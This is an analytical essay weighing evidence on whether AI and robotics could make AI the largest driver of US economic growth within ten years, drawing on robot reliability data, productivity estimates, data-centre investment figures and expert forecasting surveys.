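Autonomous robots already deliver food in several cities, carry goods around warehouses and inspect remote equipment. Handling objects is harder, and Rivière and Denain found robots doing it commercially mainly where companies can arrange the surroundings to suit the robot. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks and stows items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and calls a person when it gets stuck. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse systems succeed more than 99 per cent of the time, and possibly 99.9 per cent.

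Robots did worse at other tasks. In early 2026 a robot could use a key to open a door, but its maker's robots had a success rate of about 52 per cent across a set of similarly difficult tasks. No robot had connected the cables inside a computer case. The closest any robot had come to assembling IKEA furniture was holding planks in place while a person put in the screws.

Test results depend heavily on the surroundings. In RoboDojo's simulations, the model that scored best in standard scenes lost 93 per cent of its score when the researchers changed the lighting, background and clutter. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* cites Stanford's AI Index, which reports 89 per cent success on a standard set of robot tasks and 12 per cent on realistic household activities. Both tests were simulated, so neither measures how robots perform in real homes. Many tests on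 real robots are small. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) criticises the usual practice of running fewer than 15 trials, which is too few to tell a robot that fails one time in ten from one that fails one time in a hundred.

The best recent result for home robots is in laundry. Clark reports that robots from the startup Sunday succeeded in 99.1 per cent of nearly 800 attempts to fold garments. The company says that improvements it made on its own robots carried over to homes they had never been in. If this holds up, it solves part of the problem that RoboDojo exposed, but only for one kind of chore, and the figures are the company's own.

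#### How long they can run without help

A robot with a success rate of 99 per cent still makes many mistakes in a working day. If a warehouse robot picks an item every ten seconds, it makes a mistake every 17 minutes on average. At 99.9 per cent, it makes one every three hours or slightly less. To average one mistake in an eight-hour shift, it would need a success rate of about 99.97 per cent. These figures don't include mechanical breakdowns.

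The severity of a mistake matters as much as its frequency. In a household that folds 20 garments a day, Sunday's robot would fail about once every five or six days, and someone could refold the shirt. A robot that drops a patient or drills through a gas pipe does irreversible harm. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) argues that more data and better training alone will not be enough, because robots also need ways to detect when they are failing and stop in time.

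#### Where the training data comes from

Robot makers can't download a record of human movement comparable to the text on the internet, so they have to produce much of their training data themselves. People guide robot arms through a task repeatedly, and the model learns from the recordings. The need for these recordings is one reason so many humanoids go to laboratories and data-collection centres, where staff operate them to record movements. Counterpoint also describes shops and unstaffed pharmacies as useful places to gather data.

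The amount of data needed for each new task may be falling. Sunday trains a large general model and then adds a small amount of data from its own robots. Physical Intelligence says it collected less than nine hours of data for most of the difficult tasks that included using the key. If larger general models keep reducing the need for special recordings, the shortage of data will ease as more robots go to work and record what they do. If models need new recordings for every home or building site, robots would remain expensive to install even if the machines were cheap.

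### Whether people could stand in for robots

Since robots can't yet do most physical work, Davidson and Hadshar's loop begins with AI guiding human workers. An AI system could watch through a worker's camera, explain the next step through an earpiece and check the result. A former office worker might then wire a simple circuit or run a machine without years of training. AI could also plan the work of a whole building site so that nobody has to wait for parts.

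Factories would probably be able to find workers. If AI took over office jobs, many people would need other work, and Binder expects factories to hire more people during the early boom. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take only 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff, most of whom would not need advanced skills. They could train while builders put up the factories.

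A tenfold rise in output is much harder. If every cognitive worker in the United States moved to physical work, the physical workforce would become about 2.6 times as large. If AI guidance also made each person twice as productive, the effective labour supply would be 5.3 times as large. With the same machines, and output rising with labour to the power of two-thirds, output would only triple. A tenfold rise without more machines would require over 30 times the effective labour supply.

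Davidson and Hadshar can reply that the workers would build more machines, which is the purpose of this stage. That could raise output greatly over several years, but factories would still take time to build. Guidance would help least where workers already know what to do and are limited by the speed of their hands or the time concrete takes to set. Workers might also refuse to take orders from a system that watches their every movement, and safety rules would still require qualified people for some jobs.

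People could therefore start the loop, and would probably build most of the early robot factories. But companies can't manufacture more people, so human labor could not keep the loop accelerating.

### What would limit the build-out

The main technical limit is getting robots to work reliably in places not set up for them. More money alone might not solve this, since nobody knows how much training a robot needs to cope with an unfamiliar building site. But the limit could disappear quickly if Binder is right that skill at remote work carries over to robotics. The RoboDojo comparison between people and AI models suggests that better software would achieve a lot with existing robot arms.

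Most shortages of parts and materials would be temporary. The world already makes enough cameras, sensors and batteries for many more robots. Cunningham expects land, energy and minerals to limit growth eventually, and Binder agrees that cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. But mining is only about 1 per cent of output in Binder's tables, so even much higher mineral prices would slow growth only slightly. Without fossil fuels, he estimates that the automated economy would take closer to two years than one to double.

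Electricity is slower to expand because power stations and grids need so much capital. In Binder's simulation, generation takes about four years to double after AGI arrives, then two to double again. AI's own demand could grow faster. Cunningham expects the world's computing power in 2030 to equal about 100 million NVIDIA H100 chips, and in his example it then doubles every year. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 100 million would need 70 gigawatts before cooling, or about a seventh of average US electricity generation. After three doublings, the chips would need more than the country now generates. Newer chips do more work per watt, but their efficiency would have to double every year to keep power demand constant. In practice, a shortage of electricity would slow the growth in chips, and robots and their factories would compete for the same supply.

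Politics can limit what gets built. Residents can block a data centre, a power line or a mine even when the technology works and investors have the money. Regulators can also keep robots out of hospitals or off public roads. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* notes that Anthropic's scenarios leave out opposition to data centres and demands to pause AI.

Binder thinks such resistance would only delay the explosion. If one US state banned the robots, factories would move to another, and if the United States banned them, China would gain a much larger industrial base. If economies doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival, which is a strong reason not to fall behind. This competition makes a permanent worldwide ban hard to sustain. It does less to speed up a particular project, because a company that moves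 a data centre to another state still has to find land and wait for a grid connection.

Binder calls a few years of delay "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. That is reasonable if the question is whether an industrial explosion ever happens, but a few years matter a great deal when forecasting the next decade. If AGI arrived in 2030 and disputes over permits held up construction for two years, electricity generation on Binder's schedule would not double until 2036.

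## Adoption, spending and what the statistics show

A robot or an AI model adds to output only once somebody puts it to work, and a boom lasts only while somebody pays for what the machines make. Moll and Imas agree that AI's capabilities are exploding, but they doubt that double-digit growth will soon follow, because it would require all of the following:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
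2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines now make.
3. Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, so that technology itself grows explosively.

Moll has also bet 40,000 dollars that growth will not reach 15 per cent in any year through 2033, under the terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

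### Spending, investment, cyber incidents and research

GDP growth is roughly the average growth of all industries, weighted by how much people spend on each. If automated industries take 40 per cent of spending and grow by 30 per cent a year, while the rest grow by 1 per cent, GDP grows by 12.6 per cent. If automated products become so cheap that they take only 10 per cent of spending, GDP grows by 3.9 per cent, even though each industry grows as fast as before. As in the weak-link problem, the slow-growing industries hold back overall growth, here because buyers spend most of their money on them.

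Moll and Imas name three things that could draw spending away from automated goods: messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational" goods. In Patel's podcast interview *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas defines relational goods as those whose value depends partly on a person being involved, such as a ballet performance. Patel doubts that such services could ever be a big part of the economy, because machines could build factories and do research without people, and hardly anyone would mind. His objection holds as long as investors keep ordering machines. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, nearly all output goes into more machines, so automated goods would keep a large share of spending whatever households preferred.

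A shortage of buyers seems unlikely, because every dollar of revenue becomes somebody's income, and owners who don't spend their share can invest it. Imas and Trammell also consider a collapse in demand unlikely. Whether those investments will be profitable is less certain. In Krugman's *A conversation with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman* (2026), Bernstein, a former White House economist, called the AI boom "probably a bubble". AI companies' spending has run far ahead of plausible earnings, and they now borrow a much larger share of the money. Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, was less sure, but he noted that customers can easily switch suppliers. If a user complains to Claude about the bills, for example, it may recommend ChatGPT and provide a file of instructions for moving over. AI could therefore be very valuable to its users and still earn too little to pay for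 the next round of data centres. So far investors have not been deterred, and analysts keep raising their forecasts of the build-out.

The condition about cyber incidents is too strict if read literally. The NotPetya attack of 2017, one of the costliest on record, did about 10 billion dollars of damage worldwide by the White House's estimate. About 30 such attacks in a year, all on the United States, would do damage worth 1 per cent of US GDP, and some of the repair work would count as output. An economy growing at 12 per cent could absorb that. A bigger danger is that a few serious attacks would persuade banks and hospitals to keep AI agents away from payments and patient records, which would slow automation for years. AI can also find and repair security flaws, so the net effect could be positive or negative.

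Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. This is a fair warning against judging AI's ability as a scientist by benchmark scores, but it comes from one round of tests, and the agents' proofs of famous theorems are significant research.

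A short burst of rapid growth may not require automated research. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 per cent in 2030 with almost no contribution from faster science, so Moll and Imas go too far if they mean that a single year of double-digit growth needs all five conditions. Their case is stronger for lasting growth. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while people were buying their first ones. The dynamo kept prompting new inventions that used electricity, and the microscope made scientists better at discovery. Like the microscope, AI would have to make scientists much better at discovery for double-digit growth to continue after firms had finished automating their existing work.

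The remaining possibility is fast automation across the whole economy. Technologists reply that automating part of the economy would be enough, and Potlogea and Ho get growth above 20 per cent with 30 per cent of tasks automated. Their default setting corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, twice what Jones and Tonetti use. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, infinitely productive machines in 30 per cent of the economy would raise output by 73 per cent at an elasticity of 0.6, equivalent to three years of 20 per cent growth. At an elasticity of 0.3, they would raise output by only 17 per cent, less than one year of such growth. Extra capital would add to both figures. Partial automation could therefore produce a boom, but only if machines' work substitutes for people's more easily than Jones and Tonetti assume.

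### Why electricity and computers took decades

Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882. At the end of the century, electric motors still supplied only about 5 per cent of the power for machinery in American factories, as the economic historian Paul David showed in 1990. A typical factory had one steam engine turning a long overhead shaft, with belts running down to each machine. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shaft, which saved a little fuel. The big gains came when each machine got its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in a single-storey building with no shaft to support, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. This usually required a new factory, which owners didn't build until the old one wore out, so productivity didn't surge until the 1920s.

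Computers followed a similar path. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. According to Platypus Economics' *AI Won't Fix Our Debt*, the gains from the personal computer took about twenty years to spread because firms had to reorganise their work first. US labour productivity growth then rose from about 1.5 per cent a year to about 3 per cent between 1995 and the mid-2000s, before falling back. Even if computers caused the whole rise, they added at most about 1.5 percentage points, less than the 2 points that would make AI the largest driver of growth.

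The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built a general argument on this history in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. "Normal" is a slightly misleading word for it, since their examples of normal technologies include electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They separate four stages:

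- Invention produces new methods, such as large language models.
- Innovation turns the methods into products.
- Adoption is the decision by a person or firm to use a product.
- Diffusion is the slower process in which organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of it.

Each stage can move only so fast, and faster invention does not remove the limits on the others. The later stages also slow the earlier ones, because developers learn what to fix only when people use the product. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* illustrates this by comparing DeepMind's AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any human after about three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which still could not drive in snow after some twenty years of road trials. The cars could not learn by trial and error as freely as AlphaZero did, because crashes kill people and lost chess games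 do no harm.

This argument is strong for medicine and driving but much weaker for software, where a failed test does little harm. AI has advanced fastest where it can practise by repeated trial and error, as AlphaZero did. How far the speed limit applies therefore depends on how much of the economy resembles driving, which neither side has measured.

By November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expected capabilities to keep improving quickly and took seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still thought that human and organisational change would determine how quickly AI spread through the economy. Even if AI designs a promising drug in a week, patients must take it for months or years before anyone knows whether it is safe. Kapoor and colleagues think most sceptics stop at that delay, when it would be more useful to ask whether regulators could speed up trials, for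 instance by accepting more testing on computers. They also criticise bans on AI legal advice. Slow diffusion is therefore partly a matter of choice, and forecasts that assume it will continue could be wrong if governments wanted the gains badly enough.

### Whether AI could spread itself

Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory around itself, an AI agent can help a firm adopt it. It can write the software that connects it to the firm's old systems, read the manuals, convert the files and teach the staff. Furman's story about Claude helping a customer to leave is a small example. Customers also need no new building, because agents run in remote data centres. The sudden spread of coding tools that Clark described in Bangkok is consistent with this, and it is the best argument against a direct comparison with electricity.

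Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, is more cautious than this argument suggests. In a debate with Furman at Harvard on 24 September, he said that a capable model also needs context, meaning the facts about a business that make the model's answers useful (Zhao 2026, a Chinese transcript published for the financial site Wallstreetcn). In large companies these facts are held in separate departments behind data firewalls, and some exist only in employees' heads. Unless a company pays to reorganise its data, he said, the model may make little difference.

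As a rough illustration of how much agents could help, suppose a hospital would take ten years to reorganise around AI, with four years for programming, data and training and six for approvals, contracts, new job descriptions and disputes over liability. If agents did the four years' work ten times faster, the whole process would still take 6.4 years. To finish in under three years, the hospital would also have to cut the other six years by more than half.

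New firms could avoid some of this by starting with agents and hiring few people, much as new factories were once built around electric motors. They might take customers from older rivals long before those rivals reorganise. This could happen quickly in design or bookkeeping, but it is slower where a newcomer needs a licence, a hospital building or a reputation built over twenty years. AI will probably spread faster than electricity did, but even if it takes a few years instead of four decades, that would still take up much of the ten-year forecast period.

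### Acemoglu's estimate and what has changed since

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize that year, published one of the lowest estimates of AI's effect on productivity. According to AI Frontiers, he estimated that AI would raise productivity by 0.71 per cent over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the cost it saves on them.

Acemoglu took 19.9 per cent of work as exposed to AI and assumed that within ten years firms would find it profitable to use AI in 23 per cent of that, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Experiments suggested that AI cut labour costs on a task by 27 per cent. Since labour was 57 per cent of total costs, the total cost of a task fell by 15.4 per cent.

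0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7 per cent over ten years

That is 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then reduced it further, because the experiments had studied fairly easy tasks.

The multiplication is sound for modest changes, but small errors in the inputs add up. Doubling the exposed share, the profitable share and the labour saving raises the result eightfold, to about 0.55 points a year. Later evidence has changed all three inputs to some degree:

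- The exposed share came from judgements about language models of the GPT-4 generation, before agents could finish long tasks alone. McCrory says that in about half of US jobs, people now use Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks, although nobody uses it for every task in a job.
- The profitable share came from a study of computer vision, which often needs costly custom systems. Language models have since become about three times as efficient each year, according to an estimate that Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, cite. At that rate, a task that was too expensive by a factor of five in 2024 would pay for itself in 2026.
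- The labour saving came from experiments with chatbots that helped people to write or to answer customers. Agents that do the whole task can save much more, though people have to spend some of the time they gain on checking the work.

McCrory estimates, from how long users' tasks take with and without AI, that today's models could add 1.8 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth if their use spread across the economy over ten years. Part of that would come from extra equipment, so the comparable figure for TFP is about 1.1 points, or 15 times Acemoglu's. The estimate comes from a company that sells the product, and it is based on tasks that people gave to an AI because they expected it to do well. Even if the estimate is right, 1.8 points would not quite make AI the largest driver of growth.

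An extra 2 points a year, sustained for ten years, is a gain of about 20 per cent. By Acemoglu's formula, if AI halved labour costs wherever firms used it, they would have to use it in about 70 per cent of all tasks to reach that gain, or about 40 per cent if they also invested enough to match the higher productivity. Acemoglu was writing about the tasks that AI models of the time could do, as the quotation in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) makes clear. His low estimate was reasonable for those models but is a poor guide to the 2030s.

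### How much firms use AI

Estimates of AI use differ widely because they count different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports US Census data showing that about 18 per cent of firms were using AI at the end of 2025. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* cites a survey of nearly 6,000 senior managers in four countries, taken at almost the same time, which found that 69 per cent of businesses were using it. Most American firms are tiny, and a count of firms gives a hairdresser the same weight as a bank, whereas surveys of chief financial officers leave out businesses as small as a hairdresser's.

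How intensively firms use AI matters more for growth than either number. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed US executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that use was "widespread but shallow". The executives believed AI had raised their firms' productivity by more than the firms' figures showed. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

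Narayanan turned this into a productivity estimate in slides for a World Bank event. About 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. If AI saves a quarter of the time on that work, labour productivity rises by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent in total. The figures on hours predate the latest agents, which can work for hours unattended, so human hours will become a worse measure of use.

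### Productivity so far

Furman said at Harvard that US output per hour had grown by 13 per cent since 2019, or about 1.8 per cent a year. It grew slightly more slowly, by roughly 1.5 per cent a year, between the financial crisis and the pandemic. He thought AI might account for half a percentage point of the 13 per cent increase, or none of it, and he saw no real rise in total factor productivity growth. Unemployment was 4.1 per cent. Official forecasters did not expect a break from trend either. According to Zhao, the Congressional Budget Office projected long-run growth of 1.7 per cent, and the most optimistic view at the Federal Reserve was about 2.4 per cent.

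Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup in productivity mostly began before generative AI spread. If AI were responsible, productivity should have accelerated most in the industries that use AI most, but CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* found that none of six measures of exposure to AI predicted which industries accelerated. CSIS suggests that firms kept more staff than they needed after the pandemic and then reduced the surplus, which raises output per hour without new technology.

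The industry figures end in 2024, before most firms had a useful AI agent. More recent data look somewhat better for AI. McCrory said that productivity has grown faster in the parts of the economy that use AI heavily, and that the difference is no longer hard to see. Imas had expected the gains to appear in national statistics soon. In the March 2026 update of *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, written after a large upward revision to the data, he concluded that they were beginning to. His conclusion carries some weight because he has argued publicly against explosive growth, but later revisions could remove part of the gain.

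We should expect an effect this faint for now. Anthropic's own formula gives a total gain from AI of about 0.4 per cent by mid-2026. Spread over two or three years, that is smaller than ordinary revisions to GDP. We therefore can't yet tell from the statistics whether the gains from AI will grow quickly or slowly.

AI may also lower measured productivity before raising it, because firms first do preparatory work that isn't counted as output. Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a day. If five of them spend a year rebuilding its data systems for AI, output falls to 95. When they return to their old jobs, the better systems raise output to 110. Measured productivity falls by 5 per cent and then jumps by 16 per cent, although the lasting gain is 10 per cent. Furman offered himself as an example, saying he felt that he had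 written 900,000 lines of code in six months and had little else to show for it yet. The J-curve is plausible, but its supporters can use it to excuse any disappointing figure unless they say by what date the gains should appear.

### The data centre boom

AI has affected spending much more visibly. Furman's *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026) puts spending on data centres and on computing and communications equipment at about 840 billion dollars a year, or 2.5 per cent of US GDP. It has already passed the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. According to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026), some economists calculated that AI investment produced 39 or even 92 per cent of US growth in 2025, while Goldman Sachs put the contribution at "basically zero".

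They disagree mainly about imports. GDP counts only what a country produces. If a company spends 100 dollars on a data centre and 75 of those go on chips and equipment from Asia, US output rises by 25 dollars. Furman compared actual spending with its earlier trend and found an increase worth 1.3 per cent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that three-quarters of the increase went on imports, which leaves about 0.3 per cent of GDP.

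Furman then used the Federal Reserve's large model of the economy, which also accounts for higher interest rates and other side effects. GDP again came out about 0.3 per cent higher than without the boom. Adding the rise in share prices, which makes shareholders spend more, brought the total to 0.6 per cent. The build-out accelerated in mid-2024, so even the larger figure amounts to less than 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. By this measure AI is nowhere near the largest driver of growth, though his estimates exclude any productivity gains.

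During the AI boom, private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent. Factory construction is down 22 per cent in a year. High interest rates are probably part of the reason, and AI spending helps to keep them high when the economy is already close to full employment. An industrial explosion would need factories, power stations and data centres to expand together, but for now only data centres are growing fast, while power construction has risen less.

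If data centre spending keeps growing by another half a per cent of GDP each year, then in Furman's model, GDP would be 0.7 per cent higher by the end of 2028. If the boom ends and AI shares lose their gains, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. He warns that this is one model, and that a real crash could be worse if it damaged lenders.

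### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Nordhaus published the final version of his 2015 paper in 2021. A forum summary, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, lists six tests from the paper and reports his conclusion that there will be no singularity before 2100. The table compares each test with what Federal Reserve staff, Korinek's team and Furman report for 2026.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | United States in 2026 |
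|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth accelerates | Slowing | Slightly faster, about 1.8% a year since 2019 |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | Rising slowly | About 40% |
| Capital goods become very cheap | Falling slowly, apart from computers | Memory chips and other data centre inputs have become dearer |
| Capital grows much faster than output | No | Business investment at its highest share of GDP since 1982 |
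| Information equipment dominates capital | Rising slowly | About an eighth of private investment |
| Wage growth accelerates | Slowing | No clear effect from AI |

None of the six shows a singularity approaching. A few have moved in that direction, investment most of all. Chip prices have moved the other way, rising because demand exceeds what factories can make. This is a sign of a boom hitting physical limits, and the trend could reverse when new factories open.

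The tests are better at ruling out a singularity that has already begun than at predicting one. If capital's share kept rising as fast as in Anthropic's extreme scenario, it would reach 100 per cent around 2040. That rise would look like a sign of a singularity on Nordhaus's list, even though the scenario's model rules one out. The tests could also fail to detect a real singularity until shortly before it came. If several tests turned positive together and stayed positive for some years, that would be much better evidence than any single positive test.

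### What interest rates would show

People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save now and good reason to borrow. If most investors expected explosive growth, lenders would therefore demand much higher interest. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed this as a test of AI forecasts in 2023. A standard formula for the interest rate after inflation is

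r = i + cg

Here g is the expected growth of consumption per person, i is how strongly people prefer to have things sooner, and c is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With i at 1 per cent and c at 1, expected growth of 2 per cent gives an interest rate of 3 per cent. If investors expected five years of growth at 2 per cent and then five at 15 per cent, average growth would be 8.5 per cent and the ten-year interest rate would be 9.5 per cent.

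Long-term inflation-protected US government bonds paid around 2 to 2.5 per cent for most of 2025. Investors were clearly not counting on explosive growth within the life of those bonds. Anyone who was sure of it could have made a large profit by betting against the bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. A promise of 100 dollars in ten years, after inflation, is worth 78 dollars today at an interest rate of 2.5 per cent and 40 dollars at 9.5 per cent.

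A rise in interest rates would be harder to interpret than the absence of one. Heavy borrowing for data centres and government deficits both push rates up, regardless of what investors expect from AI. Fear of a catastrophe would also raise rates, since people who think they may not be alive in ten years also have little reason to save. Fear of losing one's job lowers rates, because worried workers save more. If a few owners received most of the gains from AI, the typical saver would not expect to be richer. A modest rate is still good evidence of what investors believe, but few of them work at AI companies, and they were slow to anticipate earlier advances in AI.

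Share prices, however, show that investors expect seven companies to make a great deal of money. The value of these companies has more than tripled since ChatGPT appeared, accounting for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies. But they could make that money by taking business from other firms, even if the economy grows by 2 per cent a year.

### What GDP does not measure

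GDP leaves out the difference between what people would be willing to pay for AI and what they actually pay. If 150 million Americans would each pay 50 dollars a month more for chatbots than they do, GDP omits a benefit of 90 billion dollars a year, or about 0.3 per cent of output. Likewise, a drug that saves a patient's life counts in GDP only at its price, which falls to almost nothing if the drug becomes a cheap generic.

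Accounting rules also make AI's economic contribution harder to measure. A column in the IMF's magazine (2026) explains that companies often record the cost of training models and refining data as a current expense, even though this work creates lasting assets. The column argues that GDP therefore overstates AI's immediate contribution, by counting the huge spending on data centres, and understates its wider effect, by missing the productivity gains that spread to other firms.

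These gaps are large compared with AI's measured effect so far, and they could hide a gain of a few tenths of a percentage point a year. Explosive growth would still show up elsewhere, because an economy that doubled every five years would use far more electricity, move more freight by truck and pay far more tax, all of which officials count separately from GDP.

GDP could also overstate how much people gain from a machine economy. Suppose output doubled in two years but nearly all the increase went into robots, chips and power stations, as in Binder's fastest case. GDP per person would double, but households would consume hardly any more than before. Consumption per person would be a better measure of whether people had become richer, and for those who don't own shares, a typical worker's wages would be better still.

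## What experts expect within ten years

Any growth figure for the mid-2030s depends on judgement. Many forecasters have published such figures, and a few surveys have collected them from large groups of people.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

The most detailed survey is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Otto Kuusela of the Forecasting Research Institute and 13 colleagues published in March 2026. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they questioned five groups: 69 economists, 27 AI company employees, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. Answering took eight hours on average, so the responses are more considered than those in an ordinary poll. But only about 3 per cent of the invited experts finished,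 and just two of the economists came from a list of famous names, such as Nobel laureates.

Respondents considered three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030, as cheaply and reliably as a person:

- Slow progress: AI assists people. It writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
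- Moderate progress: AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- Rapid progress: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It cuts years of research to months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

On average, economists gave slow progress a probability of 38.6 per cent, moderate progress 47.4 per cent and rapid progress 14.0 per cent. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 12.6 per cent and the public gave it 18.1 per cent. Each figure is the probability that a panel of experts would choose that description as the closest match to reality, so rapid progress could be chosen even if some parts of its description did not come true.

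The table shows each group's median forecast of annual US GDP growth, with the two kinds of AI expert combined. The last column gives the range from the median respondent's 10th percentile to the median respondent's 90th.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if progress is rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0 to 7.0%) |
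| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3 to 9.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0 to 7.0%) |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5 to 7.1%) |

Karger and his colleagues summarise the experts' growth forecast for the rapid case as around 4 per cent, which is higher than the economists' own figures and would match the boom of 1951 to 1973. In the rapid case, economists also expect the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from about 62 to 55 per cent by 2050, with AI causing roughly half of that fall, or 10 million jobs.

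AI's share of the economists' 3.5 per cent growth depends on how much the rest of the economy adds. If the rest still added 2 points, AI would add only 1.5. But the population is ageing, and two other long-run projections put total growth in the late 2040s at 1.3 and 1.6 per cent. If the rest added 1.6 points, AI would add 1.9 and narrowly become the larger source of growth.

The survey asked about 2025–29 and 2045–49 but not the years between, which is a major gap for judging the forecast of a singularity within ten years. The first period ends a year before the deadline for rapid progress, so the most capable AI would have had hardly any time to affect it. A boom that began in 2031 and ended by 2044 would not appear in either period. Karger and his colleagues fill the gap by drawing a straight line between the two periods, which keeps growth in the rapid case between 3.3 and 3.5 per cent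 through the 2030s, but no respondent gave that forecast.

Medians also leave out unlikely but extreme outcomes. If an economist gave rapid progress a 14 per cent chance, and expected growth of 15 per cent with it and 2.4 per cent without it, her median forecast would be 2.4 per cent but her average would be 4.2 per cent. Economists' separate answers for the rapid case show that few of them think this way, since the median economist put the 90th percentile at 5.5 per cent for 2025–29. Some experts expected growth well above 10 per cent.

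Economists mostly justified their low forecasts by citing the slow spread of earlier technologies, scarce chips and energy, an ageing population and trade wars. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the 20% of respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these constraints. A few doubted that US GDP would still be a meaningful measure in such a world, or that the United States would still exist.

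### Later surveys

These answers predate GPT-6 Astra and the Navier–Stokes proof, and opinion has moved since. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs LEAP, a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by April and May 2026 the panel expected AI to have a greater impact than it had predicted nine months earlier.

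A more recent result counts against a singularity by 2030, but it is weak evidence on whether AI will be the largest driver of growth and no evidence about 2035. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports the institute's finding that roughly four in five people in every group thought the world would look little different by the end of 2030 from how it looks in 2026. The article does not name the groups, give their sizes or quote the question, but it makes clear that the question was about how the world would look, not about GDP. An economy growing at 4 per cent a year for four years would be 17 per cent larger, yet most streets, schools and offices would probably look the same.

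The exact wording of survey questions matters. According to a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report on an earlier survey after readers noticed that one question asked panellists to predict how other people would answer, rather than how likely they themselves thought an event was.

The Financial Times asked economists about AI's effects within ten years but did not ask them for a number. According to 聯合新聞網's *金融時報調查*, a Taiwanese report of the survey, 54 per cent of 94 economists expected AI to raise growth and productivity significantly in that time in many or nearly all of the G20 countries. The World Bank expects world productivity to grow by about 0.8 per cent a year this decade without a major technological change, so an economist might well call an extra half a percentage point significant, even though it would be far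 too little to pass the largest-driver test.

Economists may also be unsure of their low forecasts. In July 2026, more than 200 economists, joined by 16 Nobel laureates, called for urgent work to find out what AI is doing to the economy. *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes them as admitting that they lack the information they need.

### Forecasts by name

Individual forecasts vary far more than the survey medians, and Elon Musk has given some of the highest. NDTV Profit's *Triple-Digit US GDP Growth In 5 Years* (2025) quotes his post of 24 December 2025, which predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months and called triple-digit growth possible in about five years. By September 2026 he guessed that AI would raise US growth from 2 to 4 per cent the following year, "maybe even more", according to The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year*. The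 18 months end in June 2027, so he has more or less abandoned the double-digit forecast.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that economic growth could reach 30 per cent a year or more after superintelligence, which he expected by about 2030. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has spoken of 10 to 15 per cent. In five years, an economy would grow to 1.6 to 2 times its size at Amodei's rates, 3.7 times at Aschenbrenner's 30 per cent, and 32 times at Musk's 100 per cent.

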